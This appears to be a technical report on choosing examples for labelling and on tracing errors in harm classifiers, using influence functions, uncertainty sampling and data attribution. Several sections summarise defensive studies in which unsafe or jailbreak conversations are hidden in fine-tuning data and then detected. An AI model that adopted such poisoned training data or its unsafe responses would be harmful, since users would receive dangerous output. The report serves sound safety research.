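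Eaton concedes that squaring is hard to justify, because the aim is to lower the loss and not merely to change it. However, the sum of squares has a better justification if it measures the log-odds of the reference inputs instead of their loss. In logistic regression, a new example adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the total curvature H, whichever label it gets. The variance of the log-odds for a reference input x_ref then falls by

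p(1 − p)(x_refᵀH⁻¹x)² / (1 + p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x)

The numerator is the expected squared influence of x on those log-odds, and the denominator is close to 1 unless x has high leverage. Ranking candidates by expected squared influence therefore approximates ranking them by how much labeling them would reduce uncertainty about the reference inputs.

The rule still gives low priority to confident errors. At p = 0.999, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001, 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. If the input is really safe, its label would have almost four times the squared influence of a label at p = 0.5, but the model gives the safe label a probability of only one in a thousand. If the phrase "all immigrants." scored near 1, both this rule and uncertainty sampling would miss it.

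Eaton prefers a version that needs no reference set. It measures how much the candidate's loss would change if the penalty on large parameters became slightly stronger or weaker, then squares and averages as before. This uses the derivative of the parameters with respect to the penalty's strength, which Eaton calls the regularity tangent. It can be computed during training, and each candidate then requires one gradient and one dot product. But in the one-parameter model of a slur from earlier sections, the size of this derivative is 0.25 with one training post, 0.09 with nine and 0 with none. A post containing a slur absent from the training data would therefore score zero, so the rule would miss the inputs with the least support. Eaton illustrates the idea with a regression problem and reports no benchmark results.

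### Other guesses about the label

The table compares several ways of filling in the unknown label. Both candidates are actually safe and have a = 1, so their true labels would have benefits of 0.6 and 0.99.

| Assumption about the label | Score | Unsure input, p = 0.6 | Confident error, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's own probabilities, squared | p(1 − p)a² | 0.24 | 0.01 |
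| Both labels equally likely | a(p − ½) | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Model's most probable label | −a(1 − p) | −0.4 | −0.01 |
| Most helpful label | ap | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Probability q from another model | a(p − q) | 0.6 − q | 0.99 − q |

Treating the possible labels as equally likely, or assuming the most helpful one, can find confident errors if the reference set includes similar errors. Suppose it contains harmless sentences about immigrants that the classifier scores as hateful. The phrase "all immigrants." would then have a large positive a and rank near the top. However, a truly hateful post about immigrants with p = 0.99 could have the same a and score, so labellers would receive both, even though the model would learn almost nothing from the post's label.

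Xu and Kazantsev tested several of these assumptions using logistic regression. On a synthetic dataset with two features, they drew the ten starting examples from two clusters that misled the model. Uncertainty sampling needed 230 labels to reach 96.6% accuracy, and 170 of them came from those clusters. Averaging over each input's possible labels led to choosing nearly the same inputs as using the true labels, and it needed far fewer labels than uncertainty sampling, even counting the 53 in the reference set.

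The advantage did not carry over to real data. On sentences from film reviews and a dataset of printed letters, the practical rules did not consistently beat random selection or uncertainty sampling, while a version that used the true labels did better. The influence estimates agreed well with the results of retraining, so the missing label seems to have been the main obstacle. Even the version with true labels eventually overfitted its reference set. On the film reviews, its test accuracy began to fall after about 600 labels while the loss on that set kept improving.

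### Using the model's most probable label

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Selection for Active Learning*, assume that the model's most probable class for each candidate is correct and use it as the label when computing the candidate's gradient. They compute H⁻¹g_ref once with LiSSA, multiply it by each gradient, and choose the candidates with the largest estimated fall in reference loss. They tested the method on image classification and on finding objects in photographs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One baseline, core-set selection, picks images that together cover the pool in the model's representation space.

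| Selection rule | 3,000 labels | 9,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable class, test set as reference | 67.7% | 89.3% |
| Most probable class, initial training set as reference | 67.1% | 88.9% |
| Same as the top row, without the Hessian | 67.5% | 88.6% |
| Average over all ten classes | 62.3% | 83.0% |
| Core-set | 67.7% | 88.6% |
| Random | 67.6% | 86.5% |

The main runs used the test set as the reference set, so the rule could choose images that suited the same examples later used to evaluate it. Using the initial training set instead avoids this and keeps most of the gain over random selection at 9,000 labels, but leaves only a 0.3-point lead over core-set. The image classification tests did not include plain uncertainty sampling.

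Averaging over all ten classes did much worse than random selection. In theory that average is zero for every image, so the ranking presumably came from small numerical errors, which evidently favoured unhelpful images. Dropping the Hessian reduced performance by less than a percentage point, but CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so it hardly tests the rare cases where the Hessian matters most.

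### Assuming the most helpful label

Xiao and Liu (2024), in *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation*, calculate the benefit of every possible label for each candidate input and rank the candidates by their most beneficial label. They then assign that label without asking a human. They also tested a version in which humans label the same inputs, which is the version relevant to the proposal.

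Each run trained a logistic regression model on 300 examples, then added ten batches of ten more. The first seven datasets in the table are tabular, and the last two are images that a neural network had converted into features. Margin sampling is a form of uncertainty sampling that picks inputs whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities.

| Dataset | Random | Margin sampling | Most probable label (Liu and colleagues) | Most helpful label, human labels | Most helpful label, automatic labels |
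|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 65.2% | 69.7% | 68.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Bank | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.4% | 66.5% | 78.1% |
| Diabetic | 58.4% | 65.3% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 71.3% |
| CelebA | 82.1% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Musk | 78.3% | 79.1% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Wine | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 49.9% |
| Waveform | 81.1% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 57.0% | 53.9% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
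| MNIST | 80.9% | 83.7% | 79.4% | 86.1% | 86.7% |

With human labels, the inputs chosen for their most helpful label gave better results than random ones on six of the nine datasets, equal results on one and worse results on two. They also beat margin sampling on six datasets. These results are encouraging, but the method is not reliable, since it scored more than seven points below margin sampling on the Bank data. Liu and colleagues' rule did worse than random selection on five datasets and beat margin sampling only on CelebA.

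The automatic labels did best everywhere, although between 7 and 22 of the 100 were wrong. Much of this advantage comes from the reference set, which contained a fifth of the data on most datasets and came with true labels. Each automatic label is the one that best fits that set, so the method passes information from the set into training. A safety team could hardly accept this method, because it could label a real threat as safe whenever that lowered the loss on the reference set. The team would also have to pay people to label the reference set.

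### Taking the label from an ensemble

Yao and colleagues take the expected label from a separate ensemble of networks, each trained from a different random start on a different subset of the labelled data. If the ensemble's average probability is q, a candidate's score is a(p − q). The score is high when the main model disagrees with the ensemble in a way that matters for the reference inputs, and zero when the two agree. They pick one input at a time, then update both the model and the ensemble.

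In a simulation with logistic regression, the researchers tested the selection rule with the main model's true error, with the ensemble's estimate of that error, and without the error factor. The model learned fastest with the true error, and the ensemble's estimate worked almost as well. Leaving out the error made learning slower, but still beat random selection.

They also compared the rule with BALD, an uncertainty method that favours inputs on which randomly altered versions of a network disagree. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the new rule needed a median of 1,150 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,589 for BALD and 4,522 for random selection. The new rule needed 108 labels to reach 80%, compared with 109 for BALD. It also did best on handwritten letters, but was only about as good as BALD at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Each comparison used four runs,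 and BALD's networks had extra layers, so the choice of inputs may not explain the whole difference.

An ensemble can reveal errors that depend on which examples each network was trained on, but it is much less likely to reveal an error that the whole training set supports. Networks trained on most of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants." would probably all learn to rate the phrase as hateful, so q would be close to p and the score would be close to zero. A developer could instead take q from a model with a different source of knowledge, such as a language model given the written safety policy, but none of these studies tested that.

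### Influence after labelling

The problem of the unknown label disappears if the developer uses influence only on inputs that people have already labelled. Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, use it to decide how much of the budget each of several ordinary selection rules should get:

1. Split the batch among the rules, equally in the first round.
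2. Have people label the batch, and retrain the model.
3. Estimate how much the inputs from each rule lowered the reference loss, on average per input.
4. Give a larger share of the next batch to the rules with the best results.

Step 4 multiplies each rule's share by exp(3r/r_max), where r is the rule's estimated result averaged over recent rounds and r_max is the largest such average in absolute value. It then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If two rules have equal shares and results of 2 and 1, their new shares are about 82% and 18%. Every rule keeps at least a tiny share so that its share can grow again later.

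Gupta and Lopez ran seven tests: two on CIFAR-10, three on regression with tabular data, and two on predicting how switching genes off affects cells. Their method was never worse than random selection, while each of the five other methods for choosing between rules was worse in at least one test. On average, their method achieved 69% of the improvement over random selection that the best single rule would have given, and in its worst test it achieved 22%. The gains on images were small. With three rules to choose from on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 69.4% for random selection and 71.2% for the best rule alone.

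These tests also show how hard it is to pick a rule in advance. Core-set was by far the worst rule on CIFAR-10, with 58.7%, but among the best on all three regression datasets. Developers of a safety model could include leverage, uncertainty sampling and random selection among the rules they test, then choose based on the results.

The method can still undervalue a useful rule, because estimating each example's influence separately understates the joint effect of similar examples. For example, it would give too little credit to a rule that found nine posts with the same new slur.

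### Related rules that use gradients

Expected gradient length is an older rule that also averages over the possible labels, but it averages the gradient's length, which is never negative, so the terms do not cancel. For the logistic harm classifier, the score is 2p(1 − p)‖x‖, which is uncertainty multiplied by the size of the feature vector. The score leaves out both the Hessian and the reference set, so an odd input with large features can rank high even if it is irrelevant to any harm.

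Khosravani and Zilles (2026), in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning*, assign each unlabelled input the model's most probable label, then choose the inputs whose gradients differ most from the average gradient of the labelled examples. They found that this typically beat uncertainty sampling by entropy and was about as good as other standard methods. However, the comparison with the labelled examples may add little, because their average gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss. The score then reduces to the length of the candidate's own gradient, which is large for uncertain inputs.

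Fisher-information rules are closer to squared influence. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of inputs determines the parameters, and in logistic regression it equals the curvature of the loss. These rules choose inputs that minimise

trace(I_labelled⁻¹ I_target)

where I_labelled is the information in the labelled inputs and I_target is the information in the inputs the model will meet. For logistic regression, this is the average leverage of the target inputs, weighted by p(1 − p). Squared influence on the log-odds estimates how much one new label would reduce it.

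The inverse matters. Xu and Kazantsev tried a simpler goal without it, reducing the trace of the Fisher information on unlabelled inputs. In logistic regression that trace is the average of p(1 − p)‖x‖², so it falls whenever the model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. The model learned poorly from inputs that served this goal well.

### Why a batch needs diversity

Like uncertainty sampling, an influence-based rule can fill a batch with near-duplicates if it takes the inputs with the highest scores. Xu and Kazantsev proved that the estimated influence of a batch is the sum of the estimates for its members, and concluded that this justifies taking the highest scores. But the sum is exact only for the linear approximation, which ignores overlap between the inputs.

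The slur model shows how large the linear estimate's error can be. Suppose the training set has no posts with a certain slur, so its weight θ is 0. One labelled post raises θ to 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts an increase of 1. Ten near-identical posts raise θ to 10/11, or about 0.91, but the linear estimate predicts an increase of 10. If the ten posts instead contained ten different new slurs, each slur's weight would rise to 0.5, for a total increase of 5.

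Xu and Kazantsev's estimates agreed well with the results of retraining for batches of ten. However, they formed those batches by sliding a window along a random sample of inputs, and a batch of the highest-scoring inputs would probably contain far more near-duplicates. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing one input at a time, and warn that several inputs chosen independently could be redundant. But updating the model after every label would be impractical for a team of labellers.

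BADGE, a widely used batch method, computes each input's last-layer gradient as if the model's most probable label were correct, then picks a batch of inputs whose gradients are spread out. After the first pick, the chance of choosing an input grows with the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest one already chosen. Inputs the model is confident about have short gradients, which lie close together, so BADGE rarely picks many of them. It therefore tends to pick inputs that the model is uncertain about and that differ from each other. In a small demonstration on handwritten digits by Khosravani and Zilles, entropy sampling took most of its batch from one small region of the data, while BADGE covered several.

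A developer can also update leverage before any labels arrive, because for squared-error and logistic loss the curvature an example adds does not depend on its label. The developer picks the input with the highest leverage, adds its curvature to H as if it were already in the training set, and recomputes the leverage of the rest. In the slur model, picking one post with a new slur reduces the leverage of another post with the same slur from 1 to 0.5. A post with a different new slur stays at 1, so the developer picks it next. The same update works for squared influence on the log-odds if the developer holds p fixed until the labels arrive.

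### The gap for safety models

None of the studies covered here uses an influence-based rule to choose new inputs for a harm classifier or a reward model. Most of their results come from images and tabular data, and the text is mainly film reviews and newsgroup posts. Xiao and Liu also ran a test on pairs of sentences, where automatic labels beat the usual selection rules.

A good reference set would be harder to build for safety data. If 2.7% of posts are unsafe, as annotators found on Bluesky, a random reference set of 1,000 posts would contain about 27 unsafe ones, spread over every kind of harm. A kind of abuse that is missing from the reference set may have a relevance near zero, and a rule that multiplies by relevance would pass it over however uncertain the model was. The developer could add known examples of each harm to the reference set, but that works only for harms someone has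 already thought of. For other harms, the developer could spend part of the budget on inputs with high leverage, which can be computed without a reference set.

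## Choosing labels for harm classifiers

The closest test of influence on a harm classifier dates from 2020 and concerns labels already in the training set. OpenAI and Google have described choosing new inputs by high scores, uncertainty and clustering, but not by influence. More recent attribution work addresses a different task, finding unsafe examples in the training data of chat models, but it compares influence with methods of finding bad data that need less compute.

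### Tracing missed abuse to mislabelled posts

Perspective API, a classifier from Google and Jigsaw, gave low toxicity scores to many insults that contain no slur or threat, such as jokes that rely on a stereotype. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, tried to find such posts using a few known examples. Perspective's training data is private, so they trained a student model, a version of the small 2018 language model BERT, to reproduce Perspective's outputs on posts they did have.

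The student was trained on 12,000 social media posts that crowdworkers had judged for an earlier project. Of these, 2,000 were openly offensive, with Perspective scores above 0.8, and 8,000 were harmless. The other 2,000 were disguised insults. Most crowdworkers had found them offensive, but their average Perspective score was about 0.17, the same as for random Reddit posts. Because the student's labels came from Perspective, all 2,000 were labelled harmless, making a fifth of its 10,000 harmless labels wrong. On new posts, the student recognised 97.2% of the open insults but only 1.2% of the disguised ones.

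Han and Tsvetkov then used another 100 disguised insults as probes, which made up a reference set of known failures:

1. Give each probe the wrong label "harmless", which is what the student predicts.
2. Estimate how much each training post pushed the student toward that wrong answer.
3. Rank the training posts for each probe, and average the ranks over all the probes.
4. Check the labels of the posts at the top.

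Han and Tsvetkov compared four ways of ranking the posts. They summed gradient similarity over three checkpoints, as in TracIn, and computed the influence function with LiSSA. Embedding similarity compared the student's internal representations of two posts. Training loss ranked posts by how badly the student fitted their labels, without using the probes, and they treated it as the equivalent of uncertainty sampling. They then corrected the wrong labels among the top-ranked posts and retrained the student. In the table, recall on harmless posts is the share of harmless posts that the retrained student classified as harmless.

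| Ranking | Posts checked | Wrong labels found | Recall on disguised insults | Recall on harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Embedding similarity | 500 | 162 | 3.4% | 99.7% |
| Influence function | 500 | 259 | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| Training loss | 500 | 267 | 8.9% | 99.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 500 | 290 | 10.4% | 99.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 2,000 | 570 | 16.9% | 98.7% |
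| Training loss | 2,000 | 775 | 26.7% | 98.2% |
| Influence function | 2,000 | 806 | 28.0% | 98.7% |
| Gradient similarity | 2,000 | 961 | 37.5% | 97.6% |
| Every wrong label corrected | All | 2,000 | 76.0% | 94.8% |

Checking posts at random would find about 100 wrong labels in 500 posts and 400 in 2,000. All four rankings beat that, but the advantage of influence over training loss depends on how many posts are checked. With 500 checks, gradient similarity found only 23 more wrong labels than training loss, and the influence function found fewer. With 2,000 checks, gradient similarity found 186 more than training loss.

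The logistic formula from earlier in this report helps explain the order. Without the Hessian, and leaving out a factor that is the same for every training post, a post's score for one probe is roughly

(1 − p) × (x · x_probe)

Gradient similarity combines two factors. Training loss measures the first, which is large when the student fits the post's label badly. Embedding similarity measures the second, the similarity of the two texts. Gradient similarity found 961 wrong labels, compared with 775 for training loss alone and 570 for embedding similarity alone.

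It is less clear why the influence function did worse than gradient similarity, since Sindlinger and colleagues later found that gradient similarity was the weakest method in their retrieval tests. The comparison was uneven because the influence function used only the final model, while gradient similarity also used two earlier checkpoints. By the end of training, the student may have fitted many of the wrong labels, which would have shrunk their gradients. Those gradients were probably larger at the earlier checkpoints. The result therefore doesn't show that leaving out the Hessian helps.

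The number of probes hardly mattered. When Han and Tsvetkov used 20 probes instead of 100 and repeated the test five times, gradient similarity still found an average of 962 wrong labels in the top 2,000. This is useful to a developer who has only a few reports of a new kind of abuse. It also suggests that the ranking finds posts whose "harmless" label is doubtful, more than posts that resemble a particular probe. For example, when the probe demeaned women, the top post by gradient similarity was an insult to gay people.

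### What the corrections were worth

In the table, recall on disguised insults rises almost in line with the number of wrong labels corrected, whichever method found them. A ranking therefore seems to have helped mainly by finding more errors rather than especially important ones. Han and Tsvetkov did not retrain after checking random posts, but the neighbouring rows suggest that correcting 400 labels would probably have raised recall to about 13%. Gradient similarity reached 37.5% with the same number of checks.

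Flipping the labels of the 2,000 posts ranked highest by gradient similarity, without checking them, raised recall on disguised insults to 51.1%. But recall on harmless posts fell to 87.6%, because 1,039 of the flipped labels had been right. That drop would cause many false flags, since most traffic is harmless. If 27 posts in 1,000 are unsafe, as annotators found on Bluesky, the classifier would wrongly flag about 121 of the other 973, compared with about 23 after human correction and about 4 for the original student. Part of the gain from flipping may also come from the classifier calling more posts offensive in general, which a developer could achieve more easily by lowering the score at which it flags a post.

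The corrections in this experiment came from the crowdworkers' existing judgements and no one reread the posts, which amounts to assuming that a second look always produces the right label. Han and Tsvetkov warn that untrained annotators may mislabel subtle insults because of their own biases. If so, a team that sends these posts back to the same kind of annotator could get the same wrong labels again.

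The share of wrong labels was also unusually high. Gradient similarity put 48% of the disguised insults in its top 2,000, along with 13% of the harmless posts. Suppose it separated the two equally well in a set of 10,000 posts with only 100 disguised insults. It would flag about 48 insults and 1,286 harmless posts, so reviewers would read roughly 28 posts to find one insult. Random checking would require 100, so the ranking would be useful, but reviewers would still spend nearly all their time on harmless posts.

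### Why this is relabelling

Han and Tsvetkov ranked only posts that were already labelled in the student's training set, so they did not face the problem of unknown labels. They used the ranking to find labels that had led the student to make mistakes. Like any relabelling method, theirs can't find kinds of abuse that are missing from the training set.

The student makes the boundary less strict, however, because its labels came from a classifier rather than people. A developer could label a pool of inputs with an existing classifier, train a student on those labels, and rank the pool by influence on known failures. People would then label those inputs for the first time. In effect, this uses the classifier's most probable answer as the missing label, as Liu and colleagues did with photographs. Because the student trains on that answer, the influence estimate describes a real training run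 rather than a hypothetical one.

A real pool would be harder to rank than this dataset. Han and Tsvetkov left out offensive posts that Perspective scored above the disguised insults but below 0.8, and chose harmless posts that it scored as low as the disguised insults. Ordinary traffic includes many borderline posts that the student would fit badly, and these could displace disguised insults near the top of the ranking.

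### OpenAI's mix of random, high-scoring and uncertain inputs

For OpenAI's moderation model in 2022, Markov and colleagues mixed random inputs with ones that scored above a threshold for some harm or close to 0.5. They then adjusted the sample so that groups defined by metadata counted in proportion to the square root of their size. A group of 10,000 inputs would then count 10 times as much as a group of 100, instead of 100 times as much.

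They compared this mix with purely random selection over three rounds of about 2,000 labels each. About 40% of the inputs from the mix were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The last two columns show what these rates imply for one batch.

| Category | Random | Mixed | Examples in 2,000 random labels | Examples in 2,000 mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
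| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | Fewer than 1 | 13 |

Random selection was almost useless for the rarest harms, because a classifier can learn very little about threats from one example every two batches. After three rounds, the model trained on the mix was better than the one trained on random selection in every category, with the largest gains in rare ones.

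Markov and colleagues tested the mix only as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed. Selecting inputs that already score high is bound to fill a batch with harmful content, and that alone might explain most of the difference. They also left out diversity sampling because of the computation it requires, so they couldn't tell whether many of the harmful inputs were near-copies of each other.

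Perspective scored all the insults that Han and Tsvetkov studied below 0.5, and most of them far below. Selecting inputs by high score or by uncertainty would therefore have missed them, and they would have entered a batch mainly through its randomly chosen part.

### ShieldGemma's clusters of uncertain examples

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a set of harm classifiers with 2 to 27 billion parameters that check both users' prompts and chat models' responses. Its developers began with about 134,000 unlabelled examples. Language models had written 120,000 of these, and the rest came from a public set of conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic. They cut the number to 15,000 for labelling, using a method called Cluster-Margin:

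1. Convert each example into a vector with BERT and group similar vectors into clusters.
2. Have an earlier language model, Gemma 1, estimate the probability p that the example breaks any of the policies.
3. Keep the examples with the smallest |p − 0.5|, plus 10% of the more confident ones in case some are confidently wrong.
4. Go around the clusters in turn, taking examples from each, until the batch is full.

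The last step prevents a large cluster from filling the batch. If the uncertain examples included 100 versions of one joke and three unusual threats, a batch of six would contain three versions of the joke and all three threats.

Three people then labelled each example, and the majority vote decided its label. The developers used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing. About 41% of the test examples broke a policy, but many of the prompts were written to be adversarial, so the selection method only partly explains that share.

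ShieldGemma does not compare Cluster-Margin with random selection. It uses Cluster-Margin because the paper that introduced the method reported better results than BADGE and core-set selection, and because the method can handle millions of examples. The uncertainty scores used to select examples came from Gemma 1, but the final classifiers were built on Gemma 2. An example that Gemma 1 was uncertain about may have been easy for Gemma 2, in which case labeling it would have done little to improve the final classifier.

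Uncertainty sampling and expected squared influence both tend to miss errors the model makes confidently. The 10% of confident examples helps catch these errors, but it finds few of them. If one confident prediction in 100 is wrong, 100 such examples chosen at random will contain about one error.

### Google's confusable pairs of advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method from Google's advertising business that uses clusters to look for the boundary between harmful and harmless content. A language model first labels a large set of advertisements using a written description of the harmful content, such as clickbait. The method then clusters the advertisements labelled clickbait separately from those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the method finds pairs of advertisements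 that are very close together but labelled differently, and sends them to experts to label. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover more of the space.

Half of this method looks for similar examples with opposite labels, which resembles a search for conflicting support. But the labels are the model's own predictions, so a conflicting pair shows where the model changes its answer rather than where people disagreed. In that respect the method is closer to uncertainty sampling, with clustering to make the selected examples more varied.

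Some of the expert labels go into fine-tuning and the rest into evaluation, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other or stops improving. Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly everything is harmless. If two raters each label a random 95% of advertisements benign, they will agree about 90.5% of the time. If they actually agree 95% of the time, their kappa is only about 0.47.

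The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters on two tasks, one harder than the other. They trained the baseline models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. They trained the others on about 400 expert labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, collected over five or six rounds. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

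| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

A few hundred expert labels therefore did as well as 100,000 crowdsourced ones for the smaller model and much better for the larger one. But the two sets differed in label quality and in their share of violations, as well as in how the advertisements were chosen. Crowdworkers' labels had a kappa with the experts of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the selected examples were violations, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced ones. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers would also have needed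 experts to label a few hundred random advertisements. Krause and Chang found that the method reliably beat crowdsourced data only when the experts' kappa was above about 0.8, so label quality probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

The evaluation examples also came from the confusable pairs, so kappa here measures how well a model handles difficult advertisements. It could be quite different on ordinary traffic.

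### Spreading labels from known offensive advertisements

In March 2026, Kumar and colleagues described a system for Google's search advertisements that, like Han and Tsvetkov's method, starts from known harmful examples. Each advertisement is a point in a graph, and the link between two advertisements is stronger when their images and the pages they lead to are more alike. An algorithm called label propagation spreads the label "offensive" from known cases along these links. In its usual form, each unlabelled point repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values. For example, an advertisement linked with weight 0.9 to a known offensive one (value 1) and with weight 0.1 to a harmless one (value 0) would get a value of 0.9.

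The researchers add advertisements above a threshold to the known cases, then use the enlarged set to find borderline pairs of searches and advertisements for people to label. They draw these pairs from both advertisements that users saw and advertisements that existing filters had blocked. Without the blocked advertisements, the new classifier would have learned nothing from the harms that the filters already caught.

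The finished system reduced the number of offensive advertisements shown by more than 80% compared with the previous classifier, at the same rate of false alarms. It also had a new model design and many machine-written labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's contribution. Of the four methods Han and Tsvetkov tested, the graph is most like embedding similarity, which found the fewest wrong labels. However, Kumar and colleagues can use the graph to propagate labels to advertisements that no model has trained on, while gradient similarity requires those advertisements to be assigned labels first.

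### Finding unsafe examples in chat models' training data

Recent attribution work on safety has mostly studied chat models rather than harm classifiers. A chat model's training data consists of prompts and responses, and the aim is to find the few responses that cause the model to behave badly, usually in order to delete them. These examples don't carry labels such as "harmful" that a person could correct. The results are still relevant to whether influence can find bad examples better than a model that reads them.

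Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *DATE-LM*. They hid 66 to 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones, fine-tuned language models on the mixture, and ranked the training examples by their influence on 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. They ran the test with three sources of unsafe conversations. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 conversations in which a harmful request was refused, which are good training data but look much like the unsafe ones.

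The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 or less for a random one. LESS is a version of gradient similarity that uses cosine similarity and accounts for the optimiser. Representation similarity compares the model's internal states and doesn't estimate influence.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
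|---|---|---|
| Wildguard, a harm classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| ShieldGemma 2B, a harm classifier | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia with 1 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.515 |
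| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The refusals hardly affected the best classifiers, but they made every attribution method in the table perform much worse. These methods ranked many refusals near the top, because a refusal shares the subject and wording of the harmful request it answers. A similar problem could affect a harm classifier. For example, a post that quotes a threat to condemn it could rank high for a probe that contains a threat, and reviewers would waste time checking a correct label.

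The choice of measured output made an even larger difference. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and one set of jailbreak prompts, LESS scored 1.000 when the researchers measured influence on known unsafe responses, and 0.002 when they measured influence on the fine-tuned model's own unsafe responses. A procedure that begins with a model's outputs may therefore work poorly. The problem may be smaller for a classifier, because its single score has fewer irrelevant details than a long written response, but a developer can't assume that it disappears.

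Attribution did better when Jiao and colleagues removed the top 30 examples and retrained, this time without the added refusals. For all nine combinations of model and dataset, removing the examples chosen by LESS left a lower rate of seriously unsafe responses than removing those chosen by Wildguard, representation similarity or another gradient-based detector. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate on one dataset fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS and to 27.3% with Wildguard. This suggests that the examples that best match a description of unsafe content are not always those that affect the model most. But the rate was 32.0% for a model trained without any of the hidden unsafe examples, higher than after either removal, so random variation between training runs may have been large. The researchers did not remove random examples for comparison.

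### Separating the unsafe words from the rest

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderation classifiers are expensive to train and recognise only the categories their developers defined in advance. A later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, identifies a reason that attribution often performs poorly. Most words in an unsafe text are harmless, and a representation of the whole text mixes them with the few that matter. If two words out of 20 make a request dangerous and every word counts equally, the 18 harmless words contribute 90% of the average.

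Their method removes some of this noise from the representations of the training examples and the known unsafe examples before comparing them. It beat leading detection methods, most of them classifiers, at finding jailbreaks and gender bias. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with invented facts, and counting only the highest-scoring words in a document greatly improved retrieval. For a harm classifier, the gain would probably be larger for long conversations than for short posts, which contain fewer irrelevant words.

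### When a judge or a probe beats influence

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared influence with scores from a language model that reads each training example. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples and retrained on the rest.

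| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The probe here is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, not a known failure like those Han and Tsvetkov used. EK-FAC, which took the most compute, barely improved on random removal. This test favoured the judge, because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it.

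Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven habits that the language model OLMo 3 shows after chat training, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. Whichever method chose the examples, removing 10% or 25% of about 25,000 training examples rarely worked better than removing random ones. Refusal of harmful requests was the exception, and the judge and the probe were the most effective at finding the examples responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a related behaviour in a version of OLMo 2, which had learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. It reports that removing the examples a probe flagged significantly reduced this compliance.

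These results set a higher standard for influence on harm classifiers. In 2020, Han and Tsvetkov could compare influence only with loss and embeddings. A developer in 2026 can have a language model check every training post against the safety policy, then send people the posts where its judgment differs from the existing label. Such a model would easily recognize many disguised insults. Influence would still have an advantage when the language model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, or when a correctly labeled post has led the classifier to rely on the wrong feature.

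### Diagnosing gaps in refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to explain in readable terms which requests a chat model fails to refuse. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. Kowal and colleagues had used the same tool to group training data by meaning. From 12,288 features in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Habibi and colleagues kept 75 whose activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of a response beginning "I can't":

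W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

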